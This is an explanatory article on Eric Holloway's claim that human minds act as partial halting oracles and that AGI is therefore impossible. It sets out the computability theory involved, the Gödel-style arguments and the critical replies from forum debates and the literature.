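# Eric Holloway's hypothesis that human minds act as halting oracles

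## The halting problem, oracles and Holloway's claim

Eric Holloway, an American computer engineer, holds that human minds can tell whether computer programs will eventually stop, in a range of cases that no single program could cover. He calls such a mind a "halting oracle", a term from the mathematical theory of computation. A mind with that power would not be a computation, and Holloway concludes that artificial general intelligence, a program that matches people across all kinds of intellectual work, is impossible.

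Holloway has a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from Baylor University and is a fellow of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. The center belongs to the Discovery Institute, an organisation best known for promoting intelligent design. He also co-edited *Naturalism and Its Alternatives in Scientific Methodologies*, a book on doing science without assuming that only natural causes exist. He presented the hypothesis mostly on Mind Matters, the center's news site.

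### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer program. It has an unlimited tape divided into squares and a head that sits over one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. For each state and each symbol under the head, a fixed table specifies either what to write, which way to move and which state comes next, or that the machine stops. Alan Turing used such machines in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) to define which numbers are "calculable by finite means".

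Turing modelled his machine on a person. In *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, the philosopher Jack Copeland stresses that Turing had in mind a clerk with pencil and paper who follows exact rules and needs no insight. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can work out anything that such a clerk could with endless time and patience. Ordinary programming languages can do nothing that a Turing machine cannot, so any limit on Turing machines also applies to software in general.

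The halting problem is the task of saying, for any given program, whether it will finish or run forever. Running the program settles the question if it stops, but a program that has run for a year without stopping might still stop the next day.

In Mind Matters' *Human Ingenuity vs. the Computer's Halting Problem*, from February 2021, Holloway recalls thinking as a student that the halting problem must have a simple fix. His idea was to track a program's memory and declare that the program will never stop once the memory starts repeating itself. This catches programs that loop through the same states. On a machine with a fixed amount of memory, it catches every program that never stops, because the memory can only be in so many states. But a Turing machine has unlimited memory, so it can run forever without repeating itself, for instance by counting upward.

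The proof that no program solves the problem is short. S. Joshua Swamidass (2018), a computational biologist, gave a version of it on Peaceful Science, the forum he founded and the place where most of the direct criticism of Holloway appeared. Suppose someone has written a program called *halts* that takes any program, always finishes, and always reports correctly whether that program stops. Now write a second program, *g*, that runs *halts* on *g* itself and then does the opposite of what it hears:

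- If *halts* reports that *g* stops, *g* enters an endless loop, so the report was wrong.
- If *halts* reports that *g* runs forever, *g* stops at once, so the report was wrong again.

*halts* has no other answer to give, so there can be no such program.

The proof rules out only a single program that handles an unlimited range of cases. It refutes each candidate with a program built specially for it, and a real halting checker can avoid the contradiction by giving no answer about its own *g*. For any one program, the right answer is either "stops" or "runs forever", so one of two trivial programs prints it, even if nobody knows which. A person who settles one very hard case, or a thousand, has therefore not yet done anything that a program could not do.

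### Conjectures as halting questions

Many mathematical questions can be restated as questions about whether a program halts. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could check each even number from 4 upward and stop if it found one that is not the sum of two primes. It would halt if the conjecture is false and run forever if it is true, so anyone who could tell whether it halts could settle the conjecture. In an interview on Mind Matters, Robert J. Marks, the Walter Bradley Center's director, calls Goldbach's conjecture the "poster problem" for the halting problem.

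Goldbach's conjecture is still open, and Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint of 4 December, treats it as unproved. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker statement, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reports. The statement is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two whole numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors (so 8, which is 2×2×2, has three). Goldbach's conjecture would imply this statement, because a prime has exactly one prime factor, but the statement does not imply Goldbach's conjecture. In 2024 the mathematician Alexander Mangerel had proved it only for sufficiently large even numbers, and only by assuming another conjecture, the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Since the new proof covers every even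 number greater than 2 without that assumption, a program that searches for a counterexample to the weaker statement will run forever.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the primes, has a similar history. In 1939 Turing restated it as a question about whether a machine goes on printing certain figures forever, and later mathematicians found a form that a simple search for a counterexample can test. That search will never stop, because in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, using an internal AI model, proved the generalized hypothesis, which includes the original one. The proof is enormous and exists only in the language of the proof checker Lean, according to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

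### Turing's oracle machines

The 1939 paper, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, also introduced oracles. Turing asked what would follow if a machine could get answers to questions that no machine can work out. He called the source of these answers "a kind of oracle" and said nothing about its nature except that it "cannot be a machine".

An oracle machine, or o-machine, follows a table of instructions like any other Turing machine, except in one special state. In that state, it submits whatever is written on a marked stretch of its tape to the oracle as a question. The oracle's yes or no answer determines which of two states the machine enters next, and the machine then resumes following the table. In the relevant version, which Copeland describes, the oracle supplies the values of a function H(x, y), which is 1 if the x-th Turing machine eventually halts when it starts with the number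 y on its tape, and 0 if it does not.

Turing did not discuss how anyone might build an oracle machine. Copeland explains that this was beside the point, because Turing used these notional machines to sort mathematical problems into classes. A machine with a halting oracle could settle Goldbach's conjecture with one question and solve every other problem that reduces to the halting problem.

But if *g* can also consult the oracle, the same argument shows that no machine with a halting oracle can solve the halting problem for all such machines. Turing proved the corresponding result for his o-machines. A stronger oracle could solve that problem, but machines equipped with it could not solve their own halting problem, and so on for every stronger oracle.

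### "No program can" and "nothing can"

One of the first things Holloway and his critics argued about in 2018 was whether the proof with *g* rules out all halting oracles or only those that are programs. Swamidass concluded from the proof that a halting oracle is "not logically possible", but allowed one exception. If God is more than a computational machine, no program could call God as a subroutine the way *g* calls *halts*, and the contradiction would not arise.

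Holloway, who posts on the forum as EricMH, replied to this argument in the thread *Intelligence and Halting Oracles*. He wrote that the proof shows only that no Turing machine can be a halting oracle, and that concluding nothing can be one requires the further premise that Turing machines exhaust the set of all possible processes. He named this the Total Turing Premise. He did not know of a proof of it, but added that if there was one, he would accept the objection and concede that intelligent design is false.

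Holloway seems to be right on the narrow point. The contradiction requires *g* to run *halts* as part of itself, which is possible only if *halts* is a program. In Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Possible! Really…?* (2019), he describes an oracle that involves no contradiction, an infinite table that lists every program next to its halting status. Each entry is a fact, but no finite set of rules can generate the whole table.

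BruceS, a forum member, made much the same point in the thread *Halting Oracles And Law of information Non Growth*, though otherwise unpersuaded by Holloway's use of the mathematics in biology. Mathematicians reason about oracles without contradiction, so oracles are logically possible, and whether the physical world could contain one is a separate question. Swamidass then narrowed his own claim, saying he had meant contradictory "in the relevant context", where a finite machine would somehow need a view of infinity. That claim depends on what people are, which the halting theorem does not settle.

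Copeland's paper supports Holloway up to a point. Copeland argues that neither the Church–Turing thesis nor Turing's theorems guarantee that a Turing machine could simulate the brain, because the thesis concerns what a rule-following clerk can do, not every process in nature. He therefore lists "the brain is an oracle machine" among the hypotheses open to scientific investigation, but gives no evidence that it is true. His oracle machine would still be a computing machine in a wider sense, perhaps one that runs on physical processes nobody has identified yet. Holloway draws a very different conclusion about where the answers would come from.

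### From Bartlett's chapter to Holloway's posts

Holloway got the idea of applying halting oracles to human thought from Jonathan Bartlett, another Mind Matters contributor. Bartlett's chapter "Using Turing Oracles in Cognitive Models of Problem-Solving" appeared in *Engineering and the Ultimate* (2014). Holloway describes it as proposing to model the human mind as a halting oracle.

Holloway took up the proposal in November 2018, in a post that became Mind Matters' *Human intelligence as a halting oracle*. Much of it answers the obvious objection that humans cannot tell whether a loop will end when its stopping condition is an unsolved problem, as in the Goldbach search, and so are not halting oracles. Holloway accepts that people fail on such cases but denies that this settles the question. He places "partial halting oracles" between Turing machines and a complete halting oracle. These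 answer only some halting questions but still cover a set that no Turing machine could.

He then explains why it would matter if people had even a partial oracle. Suppose a lazy inventor wants to create the next hit software, which Holloway calls "Facegramizon". The inventor describes the desired result and has a computer try every possible program until one produces it. A computer that tries them one at a time will get stuck on the first that never stops. It can avoid this by running each program for a few steps in turn, but the search is then very slow. An oracle could rule out all the programs that never stop before the search wastes time on them, and a partial oracle could rule out some. Holloway infers that an oracle would have visible effects, and that one could detect it as the best explanation of them. This gives the hypothesis some empirical content, which is to its credit. A faster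 search would not be enough to establish an oracle, though, since ordinary software can also spot and discard many endless loops.

The two 2019 posts are bolder. In February Holloway argued on Mind Matters that a mind able to get past Turing's limit would count as a halting oracle, and that no program could then reproduce it. In June he answered a reader's question on the same site, in *Could AI think like a human, given infinite resources?* (2019). The reader had asked whether unlimited data, storage and processing power would let an AI handle every situation that a human can. Holloway pictured an AI with unlimited memory and a device that freezes the rest of the world while it thinks. Every program that halts would halt eventually, but the AI would never know when the last of them had done so, and the world would stay frozen. He called this an "off-the-cuff" answer. It assumes that a person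 does not face the same wait, so it applies the hypothesis without supporting it.

Holloway is more careful in the February 2021 post, written as a dialogue with a friendly skeptic. He says he once believed he could work out whether any program would halt if he watched it and thought about it for long enough, but that he was wrong. He says there are many problems he cannot solve, and he could not say whether a search for their solutions would stop. He still thinks people seem to be better than algorithms at judging whether arbitrary programs halt, and he points to programmers, who do this routinely in complex software.

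The skeptic replies with a version of *g* that consults Holloway and then does the opposite of what he predicts. Holloway uses the hierarchy of oracles to answer that the same trick works against an algorithm with access to the infinite table, even though that algorithm is right about every ordinary program. A blind spot therefore does not show that someone lacks access to the table. This answers the objection, but it gives no positive reason to think that people have access, because ordinary programs have blind spots too.

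At the end of the dialogue, Holloway considers what would follow if someone demonstrated that humans solve the halting problem better than all algorithms. An infinite table cannot exist physically, so he thinks the only logical conclusion would be that humans interact with "an infinite, non-physical realm". The skeptic accepts this hypothetical only for the sake of argument.

The hypothesis is that human minds can correctly answer some infinite collection of halting questions, when no Turing machine could answer all of them correctly. It does not require anyone to know whether the Goldbach search stops. It is much stronger than the claim that programmers outperform today's software, because it concerns every program that anyone could ever write.

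Holloway has continued to reject computationalism, the view that the mind is fundamentally a computer, and argued against it with Marks on a podcast in May 2025. According to Mind Matters' *Why the Human Mind Is Not and Cannot Be a Meat Computer*, he argued that the human grasp of abstract and infinite concepts points to something non-computational in the mind, and that AI will never fully replicate human cognition. That summary does not mention halting oracles and relies instead on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the result that any consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

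## What a partial halting oracle is, and whether a human could be one

In his 2018 post on Mind Matters, Holloway defines a partial halting oracle by starting with all the questions a complete oracle can answer and removing one. Infinitely many questions remain, and no Turing machine can answer all of them. He adds that one can remove infinitely many questions with the same result.

No program can answer every halting question except one. If a program could, a programmer could add a line containing the missing answer, and the longer program would solve the whole halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument applies to any finite number of missing questions.

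If we exclude infinitely many programs from the halting problem, whether an algorithm can solve the rest depends on which programs we exclude. Suppose we exclude every program that contains no instruction to stop. No algorithm can decide the rest, because combining it with a simple check for that instruction would solve the full halting problem. But if we exclude every program that never stops, the remaining problem is trivial, since the right answer is always "stops".

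Holloway places partial oracles between Turing machines and a complete oracle, but his example, the table with one entry missing, is as powerful as the full table, because a machine consulting it could store the missing entry in its own instructions. In *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*, Taylor (2024) discusses programs that return "true", return "false" or run forever. The task is to match the program's output if there is one, and to give either answer if there isn't. No program can always do this, because one could write another program that runs it on its own code and returns the opposite answer. Some oracles for this task are too weak to solve the halting problem, so there are oracles between Turing machines and a complete oracle.

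### Programs that answer some cases

An ordinary program can also answer some halting questions and leave the rest unanswered. A simple partial halting decider runs a given program for 1,000 steps, reports "stops" if that program has stopped by then, and otherwise gives no answer.

Better ones exist. The volunteers of the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, wanted to know how long a Turing machine with five states can run before it stops, if it starts on a blank tape. Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025), in *Turing machines deciders, part I*, describe several of the programs they wrote, each of which returns HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN:

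- "Cyclers" records the state, head position and tape after each step, with a limit of 1,000 steps. If the same combination comes up twice, the machine will repeat itself forever. This is much the same as Holloway's idea as a student.
- "Translated Cyclers" catches machines that repeat a pattern while moving along the tape, so that no combination ever recurs exactly.
- "Backward Reasoning" starts from the situations in which a machine would stop and works out what must have come before. One machine's behaviour still looked extremely complex after 10,000 steps, but only three steps backward showed that it could never stop.

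The last example looks like insight when a person does it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that the collaboration eventually settled all 181,385,789 machines it needed to, in a proof that a computer has checked. But that is a finite number of machines, so a long enough list of answers would cover them too.

A decider can even succeed on almost all programs, as Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved for one standard kind of Turing machine in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*. The tape in their model has a left end, and most machines with many states run off it before repeating a state. A quick program can detect this, and the share of machines it can handle approaches 100% as the number of states grows. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls problems like this "almost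 decidable", meaning that the hard cases are a negligible fraction of the total. Judging 99% of programs correctly would therefore not show that a person has an ability that programs lack.

No decider can cover every program, because no fixed algorithm captures all the "ever more convoluted ways in which a program can loop" (*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2025).

People on the forum did not always distinguish oracles from deciders. One contributor to *Halting Oracles And Law of information Non Growth* joked that his dog was a partial halting oracle because it runs less hard after a ball thrown uphill, which will stop, than after one thrown downhill. The dog can identify some things that will stop, but so can a program that waits 1,000 steps, and Holloway's hypothesis requires much more than that.

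### What a person would have to do

If a program halts, another program can confirm this by running it until it stops. A partial halting oracle can therefore outdo programs only on programs that never halt.

Call a decider error-free if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may give none. For a human to be a partial halting oracle, two things must hold:

1. The human is error-free too. (Someone who said "runs forever" every time would be right about every program that never stops, but this takes no ability at all.)
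2. No error-free decider covers all the programs that the human correctly judges to run forever. However good a decider anyone writes, at least one such program must be beyond it.

Whether a person could be a partial halting oracle depends on what they would answer across an unlimited range of possible questions, since anyone actually gives only finitely many answers, and a program could store those.

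Ordinary mathematical proof doesn't meet the second condition if all the proofs start from one fixed set of axioms. A program can list every proof from those axioms and will eventually reach any that a mathematician could find. The search would be impractically slow, but Turing machines have unlimited time. So a human oracle would need to recognise truths beyond any fixed set of axioms, without mistakes.

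### Are oracles contradictory?

Swamidass's first objection in 2018 was that halting oracles are contradictory. Holloway replied that this objection depends on the Total Turing Premise, which holds that Turing machines account for all possible processes. Swamidass did not accept this at first, answering in *Intelligence and Halting Oracles* that the proof doesn't mention Turing machines and relies only on what is "computable".

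The proof still begins by supposing that *halts* is a computable function, which in the standard sense means that some Turing machine computes it. The proof also assumes that *halts* gives an answer for every input, which a partial oracle need not do.

BruceS, the forum member who defended the logical possibility of oracles, also asked whether physics might allow one. He cited work on Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, solutions to Einstein's equations of general relativity in which an observer could learn in a finite time the result of a computation that runs forever elsewhere. Nobody knows whether our universe has any such region. Swamidass replied that all these schemes need some view of infinity and that nobody can build them.

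Another participant in *Intelligence and Halting Oracles* asked whether the burden was on proponents of intelligent design to show that humans can carry out processes that no Turing machine can. The burden does seem to be theirs, because the fact that oracles are logically possible is no evidence that people are oracles. Holloway said he doubted the premise because mutual information exists, a reason that relies on his separate argument about where information comes from.

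### Human mistakes

Swamidass also objected that an oracle must answer correctly on every input in finite time. He wrote that humans are "only imperfect oracles" and that software can be an imperfect oracle too.

Holloway's definition drops the requirement to answer every question, but it does not account for wrong answers. A few mistakes, say about ten programs, would not matter in principle, because one could correct them and check whether the remaining answers still outdid every decider. That comparison is harder if the mistakes never end and nobody can tell which answers are wrong.

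People do correct themselves, but if we count only the answers they eventually settle on, the task becomes so easy that an ordinary program can do it. The program first answers "runs forever" about whatever program it receives, then runs that program and changes its answer to "stops" if it does stop. It changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is always right, but nobody watching can ever be sure that "runs forever" is final.

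*Incompleteness for stably sound Turing machines* (2020) develops this idea as a model of how humans are reliable. A "stably sound" reasoner may make mistakes but eventually settles on the truth. According to the paper, a Turing machine that is only stably sound can decide the halting problem in this way, though no such machine can settle every statement of arithmetic. A human record of guesses and later corrections, however good, would therefore not be evidence of an oracle. For the hypothesis to hold, a person must be able to give answers in a finite time and never have to take them back.

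### A formula too large to check

Swamidass's next example was a program that checks whether a very large logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of "true" or "false" for each of its variables makes the formula true. The program loops forever if the formula is satisfiable and stops if it isn't. Swamidass said that "in principle no amount of human intelligence can solve" such a question.

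"In principle" is too strong, because the problem is computable and humans fail at it for lack of time. A formula has finitely many variables, so one can try every combination of values and be sure of finishing. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far more than anyone could try in practice, but Turing's clerk would get through them with endless time and paper.

The example shows that humans are not complete halting oracles, which Holloway accepts. It doesn't rule out that they are partial oracles, because a partial oracle may miss easy questions as well as hard ones. A 2021 article on Mind Matters makes a similar concession about NP-complete problems, a class that includes satisfiability and has no known fast general method. People plan routes and make schedules every day, but they can't easily find the best solutions once these problems get large.

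Still, this makes the hypothesis somewhat odd. It implies that people can find answers that no computation could supply, even though they fail on questions that a computer could settle by brute force. This is possible, but it calls for an explanation of why the ability stops where it does.

### Programs built against their judge

The skeptic in Holloway's 2021 dialogue builds a program that consults Holloway and does the opposite of what he predicts. Holloway replies that the same trick defeats an algorithm with access to the infinite table of halting answers for ordinary programs. The levels of the oracle hierarchy help clarify this reply. Ordinary programs are at level 0, and programs that can consult that table are at level 1.

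If Holloway has access to the table for level 0, a program that consults him is at level 1, so his failure to predict it is not evidence against his answers about ordinary programs. If he is himself equivalent to an ordinary program, the skeptic's program could include a simulation of him in place of the link to him. It would then be at level 0, and he would have failed on an ordinary halting question.

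What the failure means depends on whether the person is a program, which was the point in dispute. At most, the skeptic has found one question that the person can't answer, and a partial oracle may have any number of those. The objection therefore rules out at most a complete oracle, and the reply doesn't settle whether the mind is a program.

### The Gödel argument

To argue that humans are oracles, one would need to show how a person could go beyond any given decider. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose claimed to have found a way in Gödel's incompleteness theorem. According to Koellner (2018), the idea is attractive because formal systems correspond to Turing machines, and it appears that we can recognize from the outside the truths that each system cannot prove.

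Holloway has drawn on Gödel since at least March 2020, when he wrote on Mind Matters that Gödel's theorem puts the human mind "profoundly beyond the reach of our current theories about reality". He set out the Lucas–Penrose argument in Mind Matters' *Why the Human Mind Cannot Be Reduced to A Mathematical System* (2025). Every mathematical system has a Gödel sentence, which is true but which the system can't prove. Humans seem able to see that such sentences are true. If the mind were a mathematical system, it would have a Gödel sentence that it could see was true but couldn't prove, which is a contradiction.

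The same argument works with programs. For any error-free decider D, we can write a program *d* that runs D on *d* itself, stops if D returns "runs forever", and otherwise runs forever. If D returned "runs forever", *d* would stop and D would be wrong. Since D is error-free, this can't happen, so *d* never stops. A person who follows this reasoning has answered a question that D cannot. If people could do this for every error-free decider, they would meet the second condition for a partial oracle.

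But the person has to know that D is error-free. Otherwise, the argument shows only that *if* D is error-free, *d* never stops, and a program can derive that conditional too. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) formalize this distinction in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, calling a system "accurate" if it never makes a false claim and "trusted" if people assume that it is accurate. They prove that a system with both properties can't solve every problem that humans can provably solve. In their basic example, a program loops forever if the system certifies that the program stops, and otherwise stops at once. People who trust the system can prove that the program stops, but the system can't certify it.

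The human proof uses the assumption of accuracy, so this does not support Lucas and Penrose, although it may appear to. Panigrahy and Sharan say they do not aim to separate humans from all AI systems. A core objection they give to Lucas and Penrose is that humans can't be certain their own reasoning is sound either.

For example, a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, runs forever if the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the axioms can't prove their own consistency unless they are inconsistent. Most mathematicians are confident that the search never stops, but a program that uses the stronger axioms of set theory can prove this. Mathematicians would have no such confidence about an enormous system that nobody understands. If the mind is a program, its own rules may well be such a system.

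Holloway discusses a related objection, that the mind is too complex for anyone to identify its Gödel sentence. He lists two others, that the mind is partly random and inconsistent and that seeing the truth of one's own Gödel sentence is impossible, but says Penrose gives significant weight only to the complexity objection. Penrose answers that mathematicians find their results in idiosyncratic ways but all recognise a truth once someone has made it understandable. Any algorithm behind this must therefore be the same for everyone, and Holloway infers that it is "not inscrutable, but available to all".

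That doesn't follow, because people can share an algorithm without knowing what it is, let alone that it is error-free. For example, native speakers of a language largely agree on which sentences are grammatical, but none of them can write out the full set of rules they use.

A second standard reply applies even when the person knows that D is error-free. A programmer can extend D by adding the fact that *d* never stops. The new decider has its own blind spot, but the recipe for finding it is mechanical, so a program can apply it again and again. Turing studied long chains of such extensions in the 1939 paper that introduced oracles. The hard part is then recognising which further extensions are legitimate, and no program can do that in general. Lucas and Penrose would need to show that humans can, which the Gödel argument doesn't do.

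*Provability of Consistency* (2026) makes a different criticism. It accepts that Peano arithmetic can't prove the usual Gödelian statement of its own consistency, but argues that this statement demands more than consistency requires. In another sense of consistency, which the paper traces to the mathematician David Hilbert, the system can verify that its actual derivations are free of contradiction. If so, machines can prove more about themselves than Lucas and Penrose supposed. This matters less for the halting version of the argument, because the system still can't prove the single statement that the search for a contradiction runs forever. The replies about knowledge and extension are therefore more important there.

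### Are human debuggers oracles?

Programmers judge whether loops will end without constructing Gödel sentences, and Holloway treats this as a sign of something special. Two members of the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list argued about a similar idea in 2006, twelve years before Holloway's posts. Apostolos Syropoulos suggested that debugging works more or less like an oracle machine, with a human in the role of the oracle, then clarified that he didn't mean people are oracles. Ozkural (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, replied that any programmer knows human debuggers are not oracles, because an oracle must solve the entire halting problem. Syropoulos (2009), in *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation*, wrote about computation beyond Turing machines and traced the field to the idea that the Church–Turing thesis can't be true.

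Ozkural's reply would not refute Holloway, who claims only a partial oracle. But Ozkural also granted that people know something about halting: "I know that certain families of programs will not stop." This is probably the best short description of what programmers do when they debug, and it fits a partial decider. A programmer who recognises a family by some rule, such as a counter that moves away from its target, does what "Cyclers" does with repeated configurations. To show that programmers are oracles, one would have to show that no single program could recognise all the families that people can.

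Winston Ewert, a guest on the podcast of the Walter Bradley Center, with which Holloway is affiliated, agrees that any cognitive task can be expressed as a version of the halting problem. But unlike Holloway, he argues that human problem-solving can be modelled as a sophisticated algorithm, according to ID The Future's *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026).

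## From halting oracles to the impossibility of AGI

In his February 2019 post on Mind Matters, Holloway turned the hypothesis into an argument against artificial general intelligence (AGI). It has two premises and two conclusions:

1. No program can solve the halting problem.
2. The human mind surpasses this limit.
3. So the human mind is not computable.
4. AGI would be a program that matches the human mind, so AGI is impossible.

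Premise 1 is Turing's theorem. Premise 2 is the hypothesis itself, that people are at least partial halting oracles.

In Mind Matters' *Is True Artificial Intelligence Possible?* (2024), Holloway compares this strategy to the use of Bell's inequality, a limit that certain classical theories of physics must obey. Experiments on entangled particles exceeded the limit, and that one violation refuted the theories. Likewise, he argues, the mind only has to exceed one of the known limits on algorithms. This is a fair way to attack a theory, but Bell's inequality limits a quantity that a finite experiment can measure, whereas the halting theorem places no limit on any finite list of answers.

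*Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of the "Yes" side of a planned debate book, argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of cognition is uncomputable, and that no such proof is generally accepted. Holloway's argument is partly mathematical, but premise 2 is a factual claim about people.

### A recording of everything a person does

Holloway himself gives an argument that AI must be possible. As far as we know, the physical world is finite and discrete, so a finite string of symbols could describe everything a person ever does. Some program prints that string, even if it does so only by storing a copy. Holloway calls such a program a "regurgence" and concedes that it must exist in principle, although it might need more storage than anyone could build.

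He replies that nobody would call a video recording intelligent. He suggests that intelligence compresses, so an intelligent program should be shorter than the behaviour it produces. Not every string has a shorter description. For example, there are 1,024 strings of ten bits but only 1,023 shorter strings that could describe them. A compressed program for human behaviour is therefore not guaranteed to exist, though Holloway finds it "pretty plausible" that one does. He turns to the halting problem in search of a proof that none exists.

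A recording does seem to lack intelligence, but mainly because it can't respond to anything new. A big enough table could, because it would list what a particular person would say at every point in every possible conversation up to a certain length. The table would be enormous but finite, so a program could contain it.

Compressibility doesn't distinguish oracles from programs either. There are more than 10³⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits, but a full list of which ones halt can be reconstructed from about 1,000 bits, enough to record how many of them halt. A computer can run all the programs in parallel until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. Leonid Levin uses a similar method, which he credits to Janis Barzdin, that only requires knowing which of the halting programs runs longest (Levin 2013, *Forbidden Information*). An oracle's answers over any finite range are therefore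 highly compressible, although the number needed to reconstruct them is hard to find.

### Two searches

In his 2018 Mind Matters post, Holloway objected that the lazy inventor's search for a hit program would be very slow if the computer used dovetailing, which means running all the programs in turn, a few steps at a time.

Suppose the program is 20 bits long and finishes after 1,000 steps. There are about a million programs of that length, so running each of them for 1,000 steps by dovetailing takes about a billion steps in total. An ordinary computer can do this in seconds, without an oracle. But each extra bit doubles the work, and real software is millions of bits long, so the method is infeasible in practice.

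The argument would still fail if the oracle only removed programs that never halt. A vast number of programs halt, but some take longer than the age of the universe. An inventor who ran the remaining programs to completion one at a time could easily do worse than one who dovetailed, alternating between programs a few steps at a time.

A complete oracle would help far more if the inventor asked better questions. They could write a program that dovetails through the 20-bit programs beginning with 0 and stops if one of them passes the test for a hit. The oracle's answer about whether this program halts would settle the first bit. A similar question would settle the second, and 20 questions would give the whole program. A million-bit program would take about a million questions. Nobody develops software this way, but Holloway claims only a partial oracle. How much that would help depends on which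 questions it answers, and the post doesn't specify them.

In a June 2019 example on Mind Matters, Holloway imagines an AI that freezes the world while it thinks, so its speed doesn't matter. The AI has unlimited time to reach a conclusion "at least as good as a human decision", but Holloway argues that it could never determine when the last program had halted.

Holloway's standard requires only that the AI decide at least as well as the human, so the AI doesn't have to wait for the last program, as it would if it needed the best answer that any program could give. If some procedure can check whether a decision meets this standard, the AI can dovetail through all programs, check each output as it appears and act on the first that passes. The search is certain to end because the human's decision is itself a finite string, which some program prints.

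An oracle could matter where no such check exists. Suppose the human correctly says that a program runs forever. If the human has a proof from stated axioms, the AI will find it by listing proofs. If the human sees the answer without a proof, the AI may search forever. Holloway's hypothesis requires this second case, but an onlooker would struggle to tell insight from a lucky guess.

### Levin's law

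Holloway's second route to the conclusion goes through a theorem of Levin's, the law of information non-growth. Write K(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The mutual information between x and y is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

which is the number of bits one saves by describing the two strings together. Two copies of the same random million-bit string share about a million bits. Two random strings from separate coin tosses share practically none.

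Now apply a program A to x. According to the law,

I(A(x) : y) ≤ I(x : y) + c,

where c depends on A and is at most about A's own length. The allowance is essential. A program that ignores x and prints y does produce information about y, but only because it already contains y. Chance can add information too, though the probability of gaining k bits is only about 2⁻ᵏ, so a lucky gain of 20 bits happens about once in a million tries. In *Intelligence and Halting Oracles*, Holloway explains both points correctly: coin flips might produce the missing information, but one can't expect them to.

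A halting oracle would break the law by letting a short program compute the digits of Chaitin's halting probability, the chance that a program whose bits come from coin tosses eventually halts. In binary, this probability is an endless string of digits, and without an oracle no program much shorter than n bits can print the first n. A short program could find each digit by querying the oracle about whether a particular search ever stops. The search runs all programs, adds up the probabilities of those that have halted so far, and stops if the total passes a given value. The number 1,000,000 takes about 20 bits to write. Given those 20 bits, the program could return the first million digits, so about 20 bits of information about the digits would become a million.

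In another forum thread, *Eric Holloway: Wrap up Experiment on Mutual Information*, Swamidass wrote that the proofs contain no exception for incomplete oracles, and Holloway replied that a limited oracle could break the law too. Holloway has the stronger argument, because Levin considers tables of answers to the guessing task that Taylor discusses, and that task doesn't require a full halting oracle. A table covering all inputs of n bits contains almost n bits of information about the first n digits of a number like Chaitin's.

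So if people created more information, in Levin's sense, than luck would explain, their minds would not be computable. Holloway has to show that people do create that much information.

### What inventions contain

In the 2019 post, Holloway infers from Levin's law that no program can discover mathematical truths "outside the limits of its code". But people have produced many mathematical and mechanical innovations, and he finds it hard to explain these as implicit in the brain or the environment.

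But a theorem can be unknown to everyone and still follow from a few lines of axioms. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates in its current form from 1939, concerned maps whose coordinates are polynomials. It held that such a map is reversible if a certain determinant, the Jacobian, is a non-zero constant. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with an AI model, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces it:

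F(x, y, z) = ((1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* explains that the determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends different points to the same place. For example, (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) both go to (0, 2, 0), so the output alone doesn't determine the input.

A short program could have found a counterexample in 1939, given enough time. It would list all such maps with whole-number coefficients, along with pairs of points, and stop at the first counterexample. In Levin's sense, that counterexample contains hardly more information than the program. Mathematicians lacked it for 87 years because the search is long, and Levin's law doesn't account for time.

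The same goes for any theorem that people prove from a fixed set of axioms. Mechanical inventions are different because inventors learn from the world. In a discussion of DNA, a participant in *We Are Mystified by Eric Holloway* objected that the law limits a whole system but does not stop one part of it from gaining information from the rest. The objection applies equally to brains. Holloway answered a similar point in *Intelligence and Halting Oracles* by saying that one must then explain the information in the environment. That may be true, but it is a question about where the universe's information came from, and a brain that absorbs some of that information could still be a computer.

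In *Programmers*, an excerpt from their 2023 book chapter, Holloway and Marks argue that the universe is too small to generate a few hundred letters of meaningful text by chance. They conclude that an external source must have crafted the brain. Even if that were right, it wouldn't help the case against AGI, because a crafted brain could also run a program.

### The charge of circularity

Holloway's critics on Peaceful Science thought he was assuming his conclusion. In October 2018 he had written in *Intelligence and Halting Oracles* that intelligence must be a halting oracle if it can create complex specified information from scratch. Intelligent design proponents take such information as a sign of design. When Swamidass said there was no evidence that intelligence can create it, Holloway answered, "Yes, I'm just arguing by definition here." He defined intelligence as whatever can create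 such information in Levin's sense.

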